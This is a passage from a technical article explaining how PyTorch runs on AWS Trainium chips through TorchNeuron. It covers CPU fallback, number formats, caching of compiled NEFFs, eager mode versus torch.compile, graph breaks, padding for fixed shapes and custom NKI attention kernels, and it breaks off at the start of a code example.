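As an example with assumed round numbers, suppose a model has 40 layers, each with ten operators that take 0.1 milliseconds apiece on the chip. One operator in each layer has no Neuron version, so it runs on the CPU. Its input and output are 25 megabytes each, and the connection between the chip and the CPU carries 25 gigabytes per second, so each copy takes 1 millisecond. The CPU takes another millisecond to do the computation. In total, the operator takes 3 milliseconds, 30 times as long as it would on the chip.

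| Where the operators run | Time for all 40 layers |
|---|---|
| All on the chip | 40 ms |
| One on the CPU, in the last layer only | 42.9 ms |
| One on the CPU, in every layer | 156 ms |

Running an operator on the CPU once adds about 7% to the running time, which few people would notice. When the same operator runs there in every layer, the model is almost four times slower, and the operator accounts for 77% of the running time though it is only one operator in ten. A faster CPU wouldn't help much, because the copying would keep the total at 116 milliseconds even if the computation took no time.

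The real slowdown may be larger. Python normally runs ahead of the chip and keeps its queue full. Running an operator on the CPU requires its input values, so the program has to wait for the chip to finish computing them. The chip is then idle until the result comes back. In training, the backward version of the operator may be missing too, which would add a second round trip for each layer.

The warning therefore matters most when it names an operator that runs many times. Replacing that operator with a few supported ones may be enough. Developers can also move it out of the loop if it doesn't depend on anything inside, or write a custom kernel. AWS publishes a table that lists the support for each PyTorch function and explains how to detect operators that run on the CPU. The table is especially useful to developers who plan to use `torch.compile`, because by default compilation fails if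 the Neuron backend can't translate an operator.

### Number formats

AWS gives these rules for the formats that a program can use:

| Format in the program | On TorchNeuron |
|---|---|
| bfloat16 | Runs natively; the baseline for training |
| float16, float32, complex numbers, most integers, true/false values | Run natively |
| int64 (64-bit integers) | Runs natively for supported operators |
| float64 | Runs as float32 |
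| FP8 and MXFP8 | Need Trainium3 |

bfloat16 and float16 both take up 16 bits but divide them differently. bfloat16 covers about the same range as float32, with only two or three significant digits. float16 has about three digits but can't represent anything above 65,504, so large values in training can overflow.

Many programs use mixed precision, in which PyTorch runs suitable operators in a 16-bit format and keeps the rest in float32. The function for this, `torch.autocast`, works on TorchNeuron. It uses another companion key, AutocastPrivateUse1, which converts the tensors before the steps described above. In its tutorial for backend developers, PyTorch gives float16 as the default format here, so a program that wants bfloat16 should name it:

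```python
with torch.autocast("neuron", dtype=torch.bfloat16):
    loss = loss_fn(model(data), target)
```

The rule for float64 is the most likely to cause wrong results. float64 has about 16 significant digits, while float32 has about seven. Most neural networks never need the extra digits, but some of the code around them does. For example, computers often store a time as the number of seconds since 1970, which is now about 1.8 billion. At that size, float32 can only represent every 128th second. A fraud-detection model might compare card payments made a few seconds apart, and on Trainium their times could become the same number. Programmers can avoid this by doing such calculations on the CPU, which supports float64, and then moving the results to the chip.

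### Changes that cause no error

Code that calls `model.cuda()` on a Trainium machine fails at once, and the developer fixes it. Some other lines keep working but do something different. This one is very common in PyTorch programs:

```python
device = "cuda" if torch.cuda.is_available() else "cpu"
```

A Trainium machine has no Nvidia GPU, so this line picks the CPU. The program runs correctly but very slowly, while the customer pays for an idle accelerator. Replacing `"cuda"` with `"neuron"` doesn't fix the line, because the test still checks for an Nvidia GPU. Programs that use `torch.accelerator` often have a similar line that picks the CPU if PyTorch finds no accelerator, so they would also run on the CPU if TorchNeuron failed to load. Printing `device` at the start of the program reveals either problem.

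Other programs test for CUDA before they turn on a faster method:

```python
use_mixed_precision = (device == "cuda")
```

When `device` is set to `neuron`, this line turns off mixed precision, so the model trains in float32. On Trainium3, that lowers the theoretical peak from 671 teraflops to 183. Using such a script to compare the two companies' chips would be unfair to Amazon's.

Random numbers can change as well. Training uses them to set the initial weights and shuffle the data, and developers fix a starting value, the seed, to make a run repeatable. On a machine without an Nvidia GPU, PyTorch silently ignores `torch.cuda.manual_seed_all(0)`, so a program that relies on that line alone has no fixed seed on Trainium. `torch.manual_seed(0)` seeds other devices too, but a Trainium run may still differ from an earlier GPU run because each backend registers its own random number generator.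 A team can check a move from Nvidia's chips by saving one set of initial weights, loading it on both machines, and feeding both the same data in the same order.

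## Running operators one at a time

In eager mode, PyTorch's default, TorchNeuron gets operators from the dispatcher one by one and turns each into a program for the chip. For the matrix multiplication in the example layer, `h = torch.relu(x @ W + b)`, this takes four steps.

1. TorchNeuron translates the operator into StableHLO, a format for describing a model's operations that isn't tied to any particular hardware.
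2. The Neuron Compiler turns the StableHLO into a NEFF, the kind of program that Trainium chips run.
3. TorchNeuron puts the NEFF in the chip's queue, and Python moves on to the addition without waiting for a result.
4. The chip runs the NEFF when its turn comes.

The addition and the ReLU go through the same steps, so this one line of Python needs three NEFFs. The StableHLO for the multiplication is short:

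```
%0 = stablehlo.dot_general %x, %W, contracting_dims = [1] x [0]
     : (tensor<1x3xf32>, tensor<3x2xf32>) -> tensor<1x2xf32>
```

`dot_general` is StableHLO's operation for matrix multiplication. The second line gives the sizes and number type (float32) of the two inputs and the result. It doesn't contain the weights, because the chip needs them only when it runs the program. Amazon has dropped lazy execution, but it still uses StableHLO, which comes from the same open-source project as the XLA compiler.

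The Neuron Compiler builds each NEFF for tensors of exactly these sizes. With a batch of two examples, the first input becomes `tensor<2x3xf32>`, and the chip needs a different NEFF. According to AWS, TorchNeuron compiles an operator the first time the operator runs with a new shape, then reuses the compiled version from a cache.

Eager mode on an Nvidia GPU rarely involves waiting for a compiler, because most of the kernels are already compiled when the developer installs PyTorch. These include the kernels in cuBLAS and in cuDNN, Nvidia's library for neural networks. A typical GPU kernel takes the size of the tensor as an argument, so the kernel that adds the biases for one example can also add them for two. Amazon's compiler works with exact tensor sizes, which makes the first run slower but lets the compiler plan how to move the data through the chip's memory.

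### The first run and the caches

The number of NEFFs depends mainly on how many different operators and shapes a program uses, and much less on how long it runs. The model from the previous section has 40 layers of ten operators each. If the layers are identical in shape, the 400 calls need only ten NEFFs, because the later layers can reuse the ones compiled for the first.

Inputs of varying length quickly increase that number. Suppose that the sentences have up to 512 words, that all ten operators depend on the length, and that compiling one operator takes two seconds (an assumed figure):

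| Input lengths | NEFFs | Time spent compiling |
|---|---|---|
| All sentences padded to 512 | 10 | 20 seconds |
| Padded to 128, 256, 384 or 512 | 40 | 80 seconds |
| Every length from 1 to 512, no padding | 5,120 | Nearly 3 hours |

Padding is therefore still useful, even though TorchNeuron accepts any length without a change to the code. PyTorchKR likewise notes, in its comparison with the older software, that the restriction to fixed shapes remains. The restriction matters less in eager mode, because a new length requires recompiling only the operators that depend on it. The optimizer's operators don't need recompiling, because they work on weights and gradients, which keep their sizes throughout training.

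TorchNeuron also keeps compiled files on disk, so a second run of the same program can skip most of this work. It has two caches:

| Cache | Contents | Setting for its location |
|---|---|---|
| StableHLO | Translated operators and graphs | `TORCH_NEURONX_HLO_CACHE_DIR` |
| NEFF | Finished programs for the chip | `TORCH_NEURONX_NEFF_CACHE_DIR` |

TorchNeuron finds a NEFF using a key computed from the exact bytes of the translated operator or graph, the compiler's settings and the compiler's version. A change to any of these leads to a new compilation. For example, switching from float32 to bfloat16 or using a new batch size changes the translated operator. Loading different weights of the same shape changes none of the three, so a team can retrain a model and keep using its NEFFs. The first run after a Neuron Compiler upgrade will be slow again because TorchNeuron has to recompile.

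Several machines can share compiled operators if they all use the same network directory as their NEFF cache. AWS suggests Amazon FSx, its shared file storage service, for this. If many machines start together with an empty cache, they may all compile the same operators, so it's safer to run a few steps on one machine first.

Amazon's plug-in for the serving program vLLM has its own cache, which solves part of this problem. AWS's *Compilation Cache* describes a local cache that coordinates the processes on one machine so that only one of them compiles each graph. An optional second cache on a network drive shares the results with other machines and survives restarts. According to the same page, some large graphs take more than several minutes to compile. Single operators should compile much faster, but an eager program may need hundreds of them.

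Storing NEFFs on disk predates TorchNeuron. In an example from August 2023, AWS ran an XLA script that divided a 3-by-3 tensor by 0.5. The first run compiled the division, and the second, less than a minute later, logged that it was using a cached NEFF.

### The cost of separate operators

Running operators separately is less efficient even with a full cache. Lopes, who built an experimental PyTorch compiler called Torchy, argues that frameworks like PyTorch lose efficiency because they send operators to the hardware one at a time, which rules out fused kernels.

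A larger version of the example layer shows how much memory traffic fusion can save. Let `x` and `w` be 4,096 by 4,096 grids of bfloat16 numbers. The result is the same size, with about 16.8 million numbers of two bytes each, or 32 MiB (a MiB is 1,048,576 bytes). The table counts only the output and the intermediate results that pass through the chip's device memory.

| Operator | Run separately | Fully joined |
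|---|---|---|
| `x @ w` | Writes 32 MiB | Writes nothing |
| `+ b` | Reads 32 MiB, writes 32 MiB | Reads and writes nothing |
| `relu` | Reads 32 MiB, writes 32 MiB | Writes 32 MiB |
| Total | 160 MiB | 32 MiB |

This count leaves out reading `x` and `w`, which adds at least 64 MiB to the total for each version, plus a tiny amount for the bias. It also assumes that every intermediate result goes to device memory when the operators run separately, and that no later part of the program needs those results.

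The joined program can compute a small tile of the product, add the bias, apply ReLU and write the finished tile before it starts the next, so it doesn't have to hold a whole intermediate result inside the chip. A single intermediate result would fill one core's own memory, which averages 32 MiB on a Trainium3 chip.

Cutting this traffic by 80% would reduce the layer's running time by only about 12%. At Trainium3's theoretical peak of 671 teraflops, the multiplication takes about 205 microseconds. The separate addition and ReLU each take about 14 microseconds at full memory bandwidth. Joining all three would therefore cut the total from about 232 microseconds to 205.

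The gain is larger when there is less arithmetic. If the product were already in memory and the program only had to add the bias and apply ReLU, joining those two operators would halve both the memory traffic and the time. Real models contain many sequences of light operators like these between matrix multiplications.

Python and TorchNeuron also take time to issue each operator. This doesn't slow the chip down while it has enough work waiting. Suppose issuing takes 10 microseconds per operator. The addition above keeps the chip busy for 14 microseconds, so the next operator can be issued before it finishes. With grids of 1,024 by 1,024, the addition takes less than one microsecond, and in a long run of such operators the chip would be idle more than 90% of the time.

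### Adaptive Eager Execution

TorchNeuron has an optional feature, Adaptive Eager Execution, that can do some of this joining without any change to the Python code. Python can issue operators faster than the chip runs them, so the multiplication, the addition and the ReLU may already be waiting while the chip is busy with an earlier layer. TorchNeuron joins the eligible waiting operators and runs them as one operator, in the original order. If it joins all three in the example, the layer gets the 32 MiB version.

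Burn's *Optimal Performance without Static Graphs by Fusing Tensor Operation Streams* describes a similar method in Burn, a deep learning framework for Rust. In its example, fusing three operations on small tensors reduces memory reads from 24,576 bytes to 8,192 and writes from 20,480 bytes to 12,288. Total traffic falls by 55%, less than in the layer above, partly because the program must still write its two input tensors to memory.

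Printing a tensor stops the joining at that point:

```python
y = x @ w + b
print(y)
h = torch.relu(y)
```

To print `y`, TorchNeuron must finish computing it and copy it to the CPU. It can still join the multiplication and the addition, but the ReLU must run separately, reading `y` from memory and writing `h`. The layer then moves 96 MiB of output and intermediate data instead of 32 MiB, not counting the copy for the print. A leftover debugging print can therefore slow a program down, as it could under XLA.

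Joining can also change the results slightly, because it affects when the chip rounds numbers. Between 256 and 512, bfloat16 can represent only even numbers. Suppose the multiplication gives 256.75 for one output, and the bias is 0.75. Run separately, the operators round twice:

- The product, 256.75, becomes 256 when the chip writes it to memory.
- Adding 0.75 gives 256.75 again, which also becomes 256.

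If the joined program keeps the product in float32 until the end, the sum is 257.5, which rounds to 258. ReLU changes neither result. Here the joined program is closer to the exact answer, but a test that requires identical outputs would fail. Comparing the outputs within a small tolerance avoids this failure. Adding a print statement to investigate a difference might make the difference disappear, because a print can prevent joining.

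AWS warns of such small numerical differences in its TorchNeuron overview, but describes the same feature on another page as "maintaining functional accuracy". Both descriptions can be right for a model that tolerates changes in the last digits, as most do. The warning is more useful to someone comparing outputs.

The launch post, *Introducing TorchNeuron*, lists a "new adaptive eager mode with improved performance" among the software's features. Readers could easily assume that they get it as soon as they install TorchNeuron. According to AWS's documentation, however, it is off by default, and developers have to turn it on before they start their script:

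```bash
export TORCH_NEURONX_ENABLE_CONCATENATION=1
python train.py
```

Any speed test of eager mode should therefore report this setting. AWS also promises that with the feature on, eager mode performs well "without compilation overhead". That can only be true once the cache contains the necessary NEFFs, because AWS itself says eager mode compiles operators on first use.

### What eager mode is good for, and how to spot a slow run

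Eager mode is most useful while a developer is still changing the model. AWS recommends it for debugging, prototyping and inspecting intermediate values. A developer can stop the program at a breakpoint, look at a tensor and continue. Ordinary Python `if` statements and loops can depend on values from the chip, though the program has to wait for those values. If a developer edits one layer, TorchNeuron compiles only the new operators or shapes.

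*Amazon's Trainium Takes a Strike at the Training King* (Chen and Patel, 2026) reports that Trainium now runs PyTorch in eager mode the way PyTorch users expect. Chen and Patel's firm, SemiAnalysis, had sharply criticized the XLA version. SemiAnalysis engineers tried TorchNeuron on Trainium3 for a couple of weeks and liked it, despite a couple of bugs.

For long training runs and for serving a model to users, AWS recommends `torch.compile`, which compiles many operators together. *Speeding Up Your ML workload*, by Aishwariya C, Priyanka N and colleagues at IBM, gives similar advice about PyTorch in general. According to the paper, eager mode is flexible and easy to debug but performs poorly in production. The paper also explains how to recognise the cause of a slow run on a GPU. In most models, according to the paper, the CPU is busy issuing operators while the GPU is idle. When memory is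 the bottleneck, the GPU moves a lot of data but does little arithmetic.

The same signs should apply to Trainium, with two more for compilation and one for operators that run on the CPU:

| What the user sees | Likely cause | What may help |
|---|---|---|
| The first step is very slow and later ones are fast | Operators compiling for the first time | Keep the cache on disk or share it |
| Slow steps keep appearing during the run | New input shapes | Pad inputs to a few lengths |
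| The CPU is busy and the chip is often idle | Too many small operators | Larger batches, Adaptive Eager Execution or `torch.compile` |
| The chip is busy, with high memory traffic and little arithmetic | Intermediate results going through memory | Adaptive Eager Execution or `torch.compile` |
| A warning names an operator | TorchNeuron runs it on the CPU | Replace the operator or write a kernel |

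Text generation can easily cause the second problem. A language model writes one piece of a word at a time, and attention covers everything written so far. In a simple program, the attention tensors grow with each piece, so an answer of 500 pieces can require up to 500 versions of the same attention operators. Programs usually avoid this by reserving space for the longest allowed answer at the start, which keeps the tensors the same size.

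Developers can record a run with PyTorch's standard profiler, `torch.profiler`, and open the recording in Neuron Explorer, Amazon's performance tool. The tool shows each PyTorch call with its ATen operators and the chip's activity, so gaps between operators are easy to see.

A simple timer can be misleading, because the first call may include compilation and Python doesn't wait for the chip. This version avoids both problems:

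```python
import time

h = torch.relu(x @ w + b)            # compile, or load from the cache
torch.accelerator.synchronize()      # wait for the chip

start = time.perf_counter()
for _ in range(100):
    h = torch.relu(x @ w + b)
torch.accelerator.synchronize()
print((time.perf_counter() - start) / 100)
```

When Adaptive Eager Execution is on, one warm-up call may not be enough, because it could join a hundred queued copies of the layer differently from a single copy. Repeating the whole measurement and discarding the first result is safer. The run times on Hugging Face's lookup page include compilation, so they are a poor guide to how fast a model runs once its NEFFs are in the cache.

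## Compiling a whole model with torch.compile

In eager mode, the Neuron Compiler receives one operator at a time, or a few if Adaptive Eager Execution is on. With `torch.compile`, it can receive the whole model as one graph and compile it into a single NEFF.

On an Nvidia GPU, a program might compile a model like this:

```python
model = MyModel().to("cuda")
model = torch.compile(model)
```

On Trainium, both lines change:

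```python
model = MyModel().to("neuron")
model = torch.compile(model, backend="neuron", dynamic=False)
```

The `backend` argument selects the compiler. PyTorch's *torch.compile*, the reference page for the function, gives the default as `"inductor"`. This means TorchInductor, PyTorch's usual compiler, which has no code generator for Trainium. A program that leaves the argument out should therefore stop with an error. If it calls `torch.compile` in many places, it can name the backend once at the start instead:

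```python
torch.compiler.set_default_backend("neuron")
```

Amazon's promise of one configuration change therefore holds for eager mode, but compiled programs need at least two. The launch post, *Introducing TorchNeuron*, marks the device name as "the only change" in its eager example, then adds the line above in its compiled one. Code written for `torch.accelerator` otherwise runs unmodified, but it must also specify the backend if it compiles anything.

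Calling `torch.compile` takes one more line, which is easy to miss when comparing chips. If a program doesn't already have that line, changing only the device name tests Trainium in eager mode, which isn't the mode AWS recommends for production.

### From Python to a NEFF in four stages

Nothing compiles until the program first calls the model. TorchNeuron then goes through four stages, according to AWS:

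| Stage | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| TorchDynamo | Python bytecode | A graph of PyTorch operators |
| AOT Autograd | That graph | A forward graph and a backward graph |
| Neuron backend | Both graphs | Both graphs in StableHLO |
| Neuron Compiler | StableHLO | One NEFF for each graph |

Bytecode is the list of simple instructions that Python makes from source code before running it. TorchDynamo goes through these instructions using stand-in tensors, which have a shape and a number type but no values. When it reaches an instruction that adds two tensors, it puts an addition into the graph, as *torch.compile: Full-Stack Survey* explains. For the example layer, `h = torch.relu(x @ W + b)`, the graph amounts to this:

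```
product = x @ W
total   = product + b
h       = relu(total)
```

TorchDynamo follows a Python loop over 40 layers and adds each layer's operators to the graph in order, so the loop itself doesn't appear in the graph. It also records guards, the conditions under which the graph is valid, such as `x` being a float32 tensor with one row and three columns.

AOT Autograd (ahead-of-time automatic differentiation) prepares the model for training by applying the gradient formulas once, before the model runs, whereas eager mode reapplies them on every pass. The layer's backward graph contains the ReLU's backward operator and the matrix multiplications that produce the gradients of `W` and, if necessary, `x`. The forward graph gets extra outputs to supply the values that the backward graph needs.

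The Neuron backend then translates both graphs into StableHLO. It does this with its own copy of an importer from Torch-MLIR, an open-source project for converting PyTorch programs. The forward graph looks roughly like this:

```
%0 = stablehlo.dot_general %x, %W
%1 = stablehlo.add %0, %b
%2 = stablehlo.maximum %1, %zero
```

The last line is the ReLU. Eager mode would make three programs from these lines, but with torch.compile the Neuron Compiler makes one. The same graph can include custom kernels written in NKI.

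When Amazon replaced PyTorch/XLA with TorchNeuron, it kept its own compiler, neuronx-cc. AWS's *What is the Neuron Graph Compiler (neuronx-cc)?* describes this compiler as XLA-based.

On an Nvidia GPU, TorchInductor takes the graphs from AOT Autograd and generates GPU kernels for them, often many kernels for one graph. TorchNeuron replaces that step but still uses TorchDynamo and AOT Autograd. If PyTorch's developers extend TorchDynamo to capture more kinds of Python code, Trainium users benefit too, but they benefit from a new optimization in TorchInductor only if Amazon builds an equivalent.

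In the launch post's training loop, `model.compile()` compiles only the model, and the loss function and optimizer still run in eager mode. The older PyTorch/XLA software usually put the whole training step into one graph, which gave the compiler more operations to optimize together.

### What a compiler can do with a whole graph

When the Neuron Compiler gets a single operator, it has no information about how the result will be used, so the result has to go to the chip's device memory. A whole graph shows which operators use each tensor and in what order, so the compiler can join operators, as in the previous section's example, and plan the work of the whole chip.

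As part of this planning, the compiler schedules work across the engines in a NeuronCore, which can run at the same time. For example, the vector engine can add the bias to one tile of a product while the tensor engine computes the next one. If the multiplication and the addition are compiled into separate NEFFs, the addition can't start until the whole multiplication has finished.

The compiler also plans where to put each tensor. Suppose a model produces 40 intermediate results of 10 MiB each, and each operator needs only the result before it. Together they take up 400 MiB, far more than the 32 MiB or so of memory inside a Trainium3 core. But only two have to exist at any moment, so the compiler can fit them into 20 MiB by reusing the space. This works best in inference, because in training the backward graph needs many of these results later.

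Keeping data on the chip can greatly reduce latency. According to AWS's *Component Release Notes for Neuron Graph Compiler* (2026), the October release stopped sending certain 8-bit weights and results through device memory, which cut the latency of one MXFP8 training workload to about a seventh.

Finally, the chip can fetch data for one layer while it computes another. Fetching a 4,096 by 4,096 grid of bfloat16 weights takes a Trainium3 chip about 7 microseconds. Suppose that a model has 40 such layers, that each needs 20 microseconds of arithmetic, and that a separately compiled layer fetches all its weights before it starts:

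| | Time for 40 layers |
|---|---|
| Fetch, then compute, in every layer | 1,080 microseconds |
| Fetch the next layer's weights while computing | 807 microseconds |

The second version is about 25% faster because only the first fetch delays the arithmetic. The real gain would be smaller, since even a single-operator program can fetch some of its weights while it works on others. In July 2026, AWS changed the compiler to plan these early fetches sooner. AWS says this reduces waiting in models with large weight tensors.

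Some improvements require the compiler to recognize a pattern across operators. For example, a language model can look up a word's numbers in a table by building a grid of zeros and ones and multiplying it by the table. Since August, the compiler has replaced this with a direct lookup, which avoids the multiplication and the grid. AWS says the grid often takes about 256 MB. In eager mode, the grid and the multiplication are normally separate operators, so the compiler can't recognize the pattern.

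This rearranging creates more chances for mistakes. The October release fixed more than a dozen bugs that could produce wrong results. One bug could let an instruction run before the data it needed had arrived. Another made the compiler wrongly remove copies within a buffer, such as those that shift a language model's stored attention data. It's sensible to compare a compiled model's outputs with those from eager mode before a long run, allowing for small rounding differences.

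### Graph breaks and operators that don't compile

TorchDynamo can't always capture a whole function. This one contains an `if` that depends on the value of a tensor:

```python
@torch.compile(backend="neuron", dynamic=False)
def layer(x, W, b):
    y = x @ W + b
    if y.max() > 3:
        y = y / 2
    return torch.relu(y)
```

`y` has no values while TorchDynamo is capturing the function, so TorchDynamo cannot determine which branch to take. It ends the graph at the `if`, which is called a graph break. With the example numbers from earlier, the function runs as follows.

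1. TorchNeuron compiles and runs the first graph, which contains the multiplication, the addition, the maximum and the comparison. `y` is (4, −1), so its maximum is 4.
2. Python waits for the result of the comparison and takes the branch.
3. TorchDynamo starts a new graph with the division and the ReLU. TorchNeuron compiles and runs it, and the function returns (2, 0).

If a later input gives a maximum below 3, TorchDynamo captures a third graph that contains only the ReLU. The function returns the right answer either way, which is an improvement on the old `torch.neuron.trace`, which kept only one branch.

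The break still slows the program down. The chip has to write `y` to device memory and wait while Python decides what to do next, and the compiler can't join the addition to the ReLU. Here the developer can avoid the break by replacing the `if` with an operator:

```python
y = torch.where(y.max() > 3, y / 2, y)
```

The chip now always computes `y / 2`, even when it doesn't need it, but that is usually much cheaper than stopping.

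PyTorch also lists many built-in Python functions and functions written in C as causes of graph breaks. According to slides from the Open Source Summit, TorchDynamo hands the code to the ordinary Python interpreter in each case instead of crashing. A developer may therefore not notice the breaks. Passing `fullgraph=True` to `torch.compile` turns them into errors, and AWS recommends this setting for best performance.

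How much a graph break hurts performance depends on where it is. According to PyTorch, larger graphs bring diminishing returns because most current optimizations join operators that are close together. It says the vast majority of models don't need a whole graph, except in very large training runs, such as those costing over $250,000 that split a model's layers among groups of chips. This advice isn't specific to Trainium, where breaks may hurt performance more because the Neuron Compiler also plans memory and data movement across the graph.

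An operator that the Neuron backend can't translate causes a different problem. TorchDynamo captures it without difficulty, but the next steps fail:

| | Graph break | Untranslatable operator |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | TorchDynamo can't capture some Python code | The Neuron backend can't turn a captured operator into StableHLO |
| What happens by default | The model runs in several pieces | Compilation fails with an error |
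| What the developer can do | Rewrite the Python code | Replace the operator or write a kernel |

In eager mode, the same operator would run on the CPU with a warning. A model can therefore work in eager mode and fail as soon as the developer adds `torch.compile`. The failure does prevent the slowdown from running an operator on the CPU in every layer.

As a stopgap, a developer can mark the function that contains the operator with `torch.compiler.disable`. This forces a graph break, so the function runs in eager mode, where the operator can fall back to the CPU. AWS also suggests compiling only the parts of a model where speed matters most, such as attention, and leaving the rest in eager mode.

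### When the input shapes change

Each time the program calls a compiled model, PyTorch checks the guards. Jain's *Inside torch.compile Guards* explains that if one fails, PyTorch has to compile again. A different shape or number type is enough to make a guard fail.

PyTorch can sometimes avoid this on a GPU. By default (`dynamic=None`), it first compiles for exact sizes. When a size changes, it tries to compile a version that accepts any value for that size. TorchNeuron can't do this yet, and PyTorchKR says that `dynamic=False` is mandatory. The launch post's compiled example omits `dynamic=False`, which should work as long as every batch has the same shape.

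The last batch in a dataset is often smaller than the others. For example, 10,000 examples in batches of 64 give 156 full batches and one batch of 16. That small batch would trigger a new compilation at the end of the first pass through the data, perhaps hours into a run. Setting `drop_last=True` in PyTorch's data loader avoids this by leaving out the incomplete batch.

A new shape is more expensive here than in eager mode, where TorchNeuron recompiles only the operators that depend on it. With `torch.compile`, the whole graph compiles again. The table shows what this means for sentences of 1 to 512 words, if every length is equally common and each compilation takes 600 seconds (an assumed figure):

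| Padded lengths | Compilations | Time spent compiling | Share of the input that is padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 only | 1 | 10 minutes | 50% |
| Every 128 words | 4 | 40 minutes | 20% |
| Every 64 words | 8 | 80 minutes | 11% |
| No padding | 512 | 3.6 days | 0% |

Padding inputs to one of four lengths removes most of the waste. Using eight lengths instead saves another nine percentage points but doubles the compilation time. Without padding, PyTorch would compile only a small number of versions of the same function (eight by default in recent releases) and run further shapes in eager mode, rather than spend days compiling them all. The program would then lose most of the benefit of compiling.

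Padding also requires a mask that excludes the padded positions from attention and the loss. Without one, the padding can change the model's outputs.

The same choice arises when serving models. According to AWS's *Compilation*, Amazon's vLLM plug-in compiles a separate NEFF for each combination of input length and batch size, so four lengths and three batch sizes need twelve. More combinations reduce padding but make the server slower to start. PyTorchKR notes that Hugging Face's TorchNeuron examples also use fixed shapes, by padding text, reserving space for attention data in advance and generating images at a set resolution.

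Other chipmakers have this problem too. Habana's *Handling Dynamic Shapes*, the guide for Intel's Gaudi accelerators, also recommends grouping inputs by length and padding them. Gaudi's compiler has a setting for handling input shapes that vary, but it's off by default.

### When compiling pays for itself

Whether to compile depends on how many steps the program will run:

steps to break even = compilation time ÷ time saved per step

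Suppose compiling takes 600 seconds and shortens each training step from 1 second to 0.8. These numbers are illustrative, not measurements of TorchNeuron. The break-even point is 600 ÷ 0.2 = 3,000 steps:

| Steps | Eager mode | Compiled |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 8 minutes | 17 minutes |
| 3,000 | 50 minutes | 50 minutes |
| 100,000 | 27.8 hours | 22.4 hours |

With `torch.compile`, a 500-step test of an idea would take twice as long, but a long training run would finish more than five hours earlier. If the program uses four padded lengths and each needs its own 600-second compilation, the break-even point rises to 12,000 steps.

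This calculation includes no compile time for eager mode. If eager mode first had to spend 80 seconds compiling individual operators, `torch.compile` would take only 520 seconds longer to start and would make up that time after 2,600 steps. When the compiled model is already in the cache, `torch.compile` is faster almost from the start.

The Neuron Compiler has three optimization levels. Higher levels take longer to compile but produce faster code, and level 2 is the default. If level 1 took 300 seconds to compile and saved 0.15 seconds per step, it would make up its compilation time after 2,000 steps, and level 2 would overtake it only after 6,000. A lower level may therefore suit a team that changes its model several times a day.

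Real compilation times vary widely. PyTorch's *torch.compiler troubleshooting* gives a typical range of seconds to minutes for common models, and from 30 minutes to a few hours for larger ones. That guidance is for `torch.compile` in general. For Trainium, AWS's compiler release notes give mainly relative improvements:

| Release | Change in compilation time | Where AWS measured it |
|---|---|---|
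| May 2026 | One phase fell from 1,586 to 42 seconds | The customer model that gained most |
| August 2026 | Up to 64% less | Models with the table lookup described above |
| October 2026 | More than 20 times faster | Backward graph of a large mixture-of-experts model |
| October 2026 | About 12% less on average, up to 22% | AWS's internal benchmarks, from one change |

(A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its weights for each input.)

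The largest figures come from unusual cases. May's change made the phase that assigns on-chip memory 38 times faster for one customer's model, saving nearly 26 minutes. If compiling saves 0.2 seconds a step, that lowers the break-even point by about 7,700 training steps. But across AWS's benchmarks, the same change reduced total compilation time by an average of only 1.4%. A 12% reduction in compilation time would lower the break-even point in the example from 3,000 steps to 2,640.

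AWS doesn't give total compilation times or speedups for these models, so developers can't tell from the release notes how long a model must run before compiling it saves time. They have to time their own model with and without compilation. Chen and Patel are as positive about `torch.compile` on Trainium as about eager mode, though they consider the software far less mature than CUDA.

Compiling can also waste expensive machine time. If 100 machines wait ten minutes for the same graph, the customer pays for almost 17 machine-hours without any training. Developers can reduce this waste with TorchNeuron's compile-only mode, which they turn on with `TORCH_NEURONX_COMPILE_ONLY=1`. The mode works on a computer without a Trainium chip if they specify the type of machine they plan to use. They can compile the model on a cheaper CPU machine, save the NEFFs in a shared cache and rent the Trainium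 machines afterwards. Because nothing runs in this mode, a model that branches on a tensor's value may still have graphs left to compile when training starts.

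## Writing custom kernels

`torch.compile` passes a whole model to the Neuron Compiler, but the compiler mostly keeps to the calculation the developer wrote. Some operations run much faster if a programmer reorganizes the calculation to suit the chip. On Trainium, programmers do this in the Neuron Kernel Interface (NKI), a kernel language built on Python. AWS's *NKI FAQ* gives two reasons to use it: to get more speed than the compiler provides, and to add operators the compiler doesn't support yet.

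### Why attention needs its own kernel

In attention, a language model computes a score for every pair of words in a text. For each word, a step called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and the model uses these weights to average numbers that represent the other words. A text of 8,192 words has 67 million scores, which take up 128 MiB in bfloat16. A model repeats this in many parallel "heads", and the figures here are for one head with 128 numbers per word.

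If separate kernels compute the scores, the weights and the average, the chip writes the scores to device memory and reads them back, then does the same with the weights. These transfers total 512 MiB, while the inputs and final output together take up only 8 MiB. With one Trainium3 core's share of the memory bandwidth, the transfers take about 0.9 milliseconds, compared with 0.44 milliseconds for the matrix multiplications.

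A method called FlashAttention avoids most of this traffic by working through the scores one tile at a time. Softmax seems to rule that out, because each weight depends on the sum over the whole row. FlashAttention therefore keeps a running maximum, a running sum and a running total, and corrects them as it goes. Suppose that a word has the scores 1, 2 and 3, that the values to average are 10, 20 and 40, and that the first tile contains two scores:

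1. The largest score so far is 2. The sum is e⁻¹ + 1 = 1.368, and the weighted total is 10e⁻¹ + 20 = 23.68.
2. The second tile has a larger score, 3. The kernel multiplies both earlier results by e⁻¹, which gives 0.503 and 8.71.
3. It adds the new score's share, 1 and 40. The result is 48.71 ÷ 1.503 = 32.4, the same as ordinary softmax gives.

The correction in step 2 isn't in the original program, so a compiler that only joins and reorders operators won't produce it. A person has to write the kernel, or add a compiler rule that recognizes attention and inserts one.

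DEV Community's *AWS re:Invent 2025*, a write-up of a conference session, reports that two AWS engineers sped up Qwen3 0.6B, a small language model, from 0.35 to 2.99 prompts per second by replacing simple attention code with an NKI kernel. The simple code was an easy baseline to beat, so most models would gain less.

Good kernels take a long time to develop, even for Nvidia's chips. *AccelOpt* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that attention kernels for the H100 GPU reached about 37% of the chip's theoretical peak a year after its release and approached 85% a year later.

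### CUDA and Triton kernels on Trainium

A CUDA kernel describes the work of one thread, and the GPU runs thousands of threads at once. This one applies ReLU:

```cpp
__global__ void relu(float* x, int n) {
    int i = blockIdx.x * blockDim.x + threadIdx.x;
    if (i < n) x[i] = fmaxf(x[i], 0.0f);
}
```

Each thread works out its own number `i` and changes one element. Nvidia's compiler turns the code into instructions for Nvidia GPUs, which a Trainium chip can't run. Recompiling wouldn't solve the problem, because a NeuronCore has no comparable threads. It has a few large engines, and each instruction processes a whole tile of data. In NKI, the same operation on one tile looks like this:

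```python
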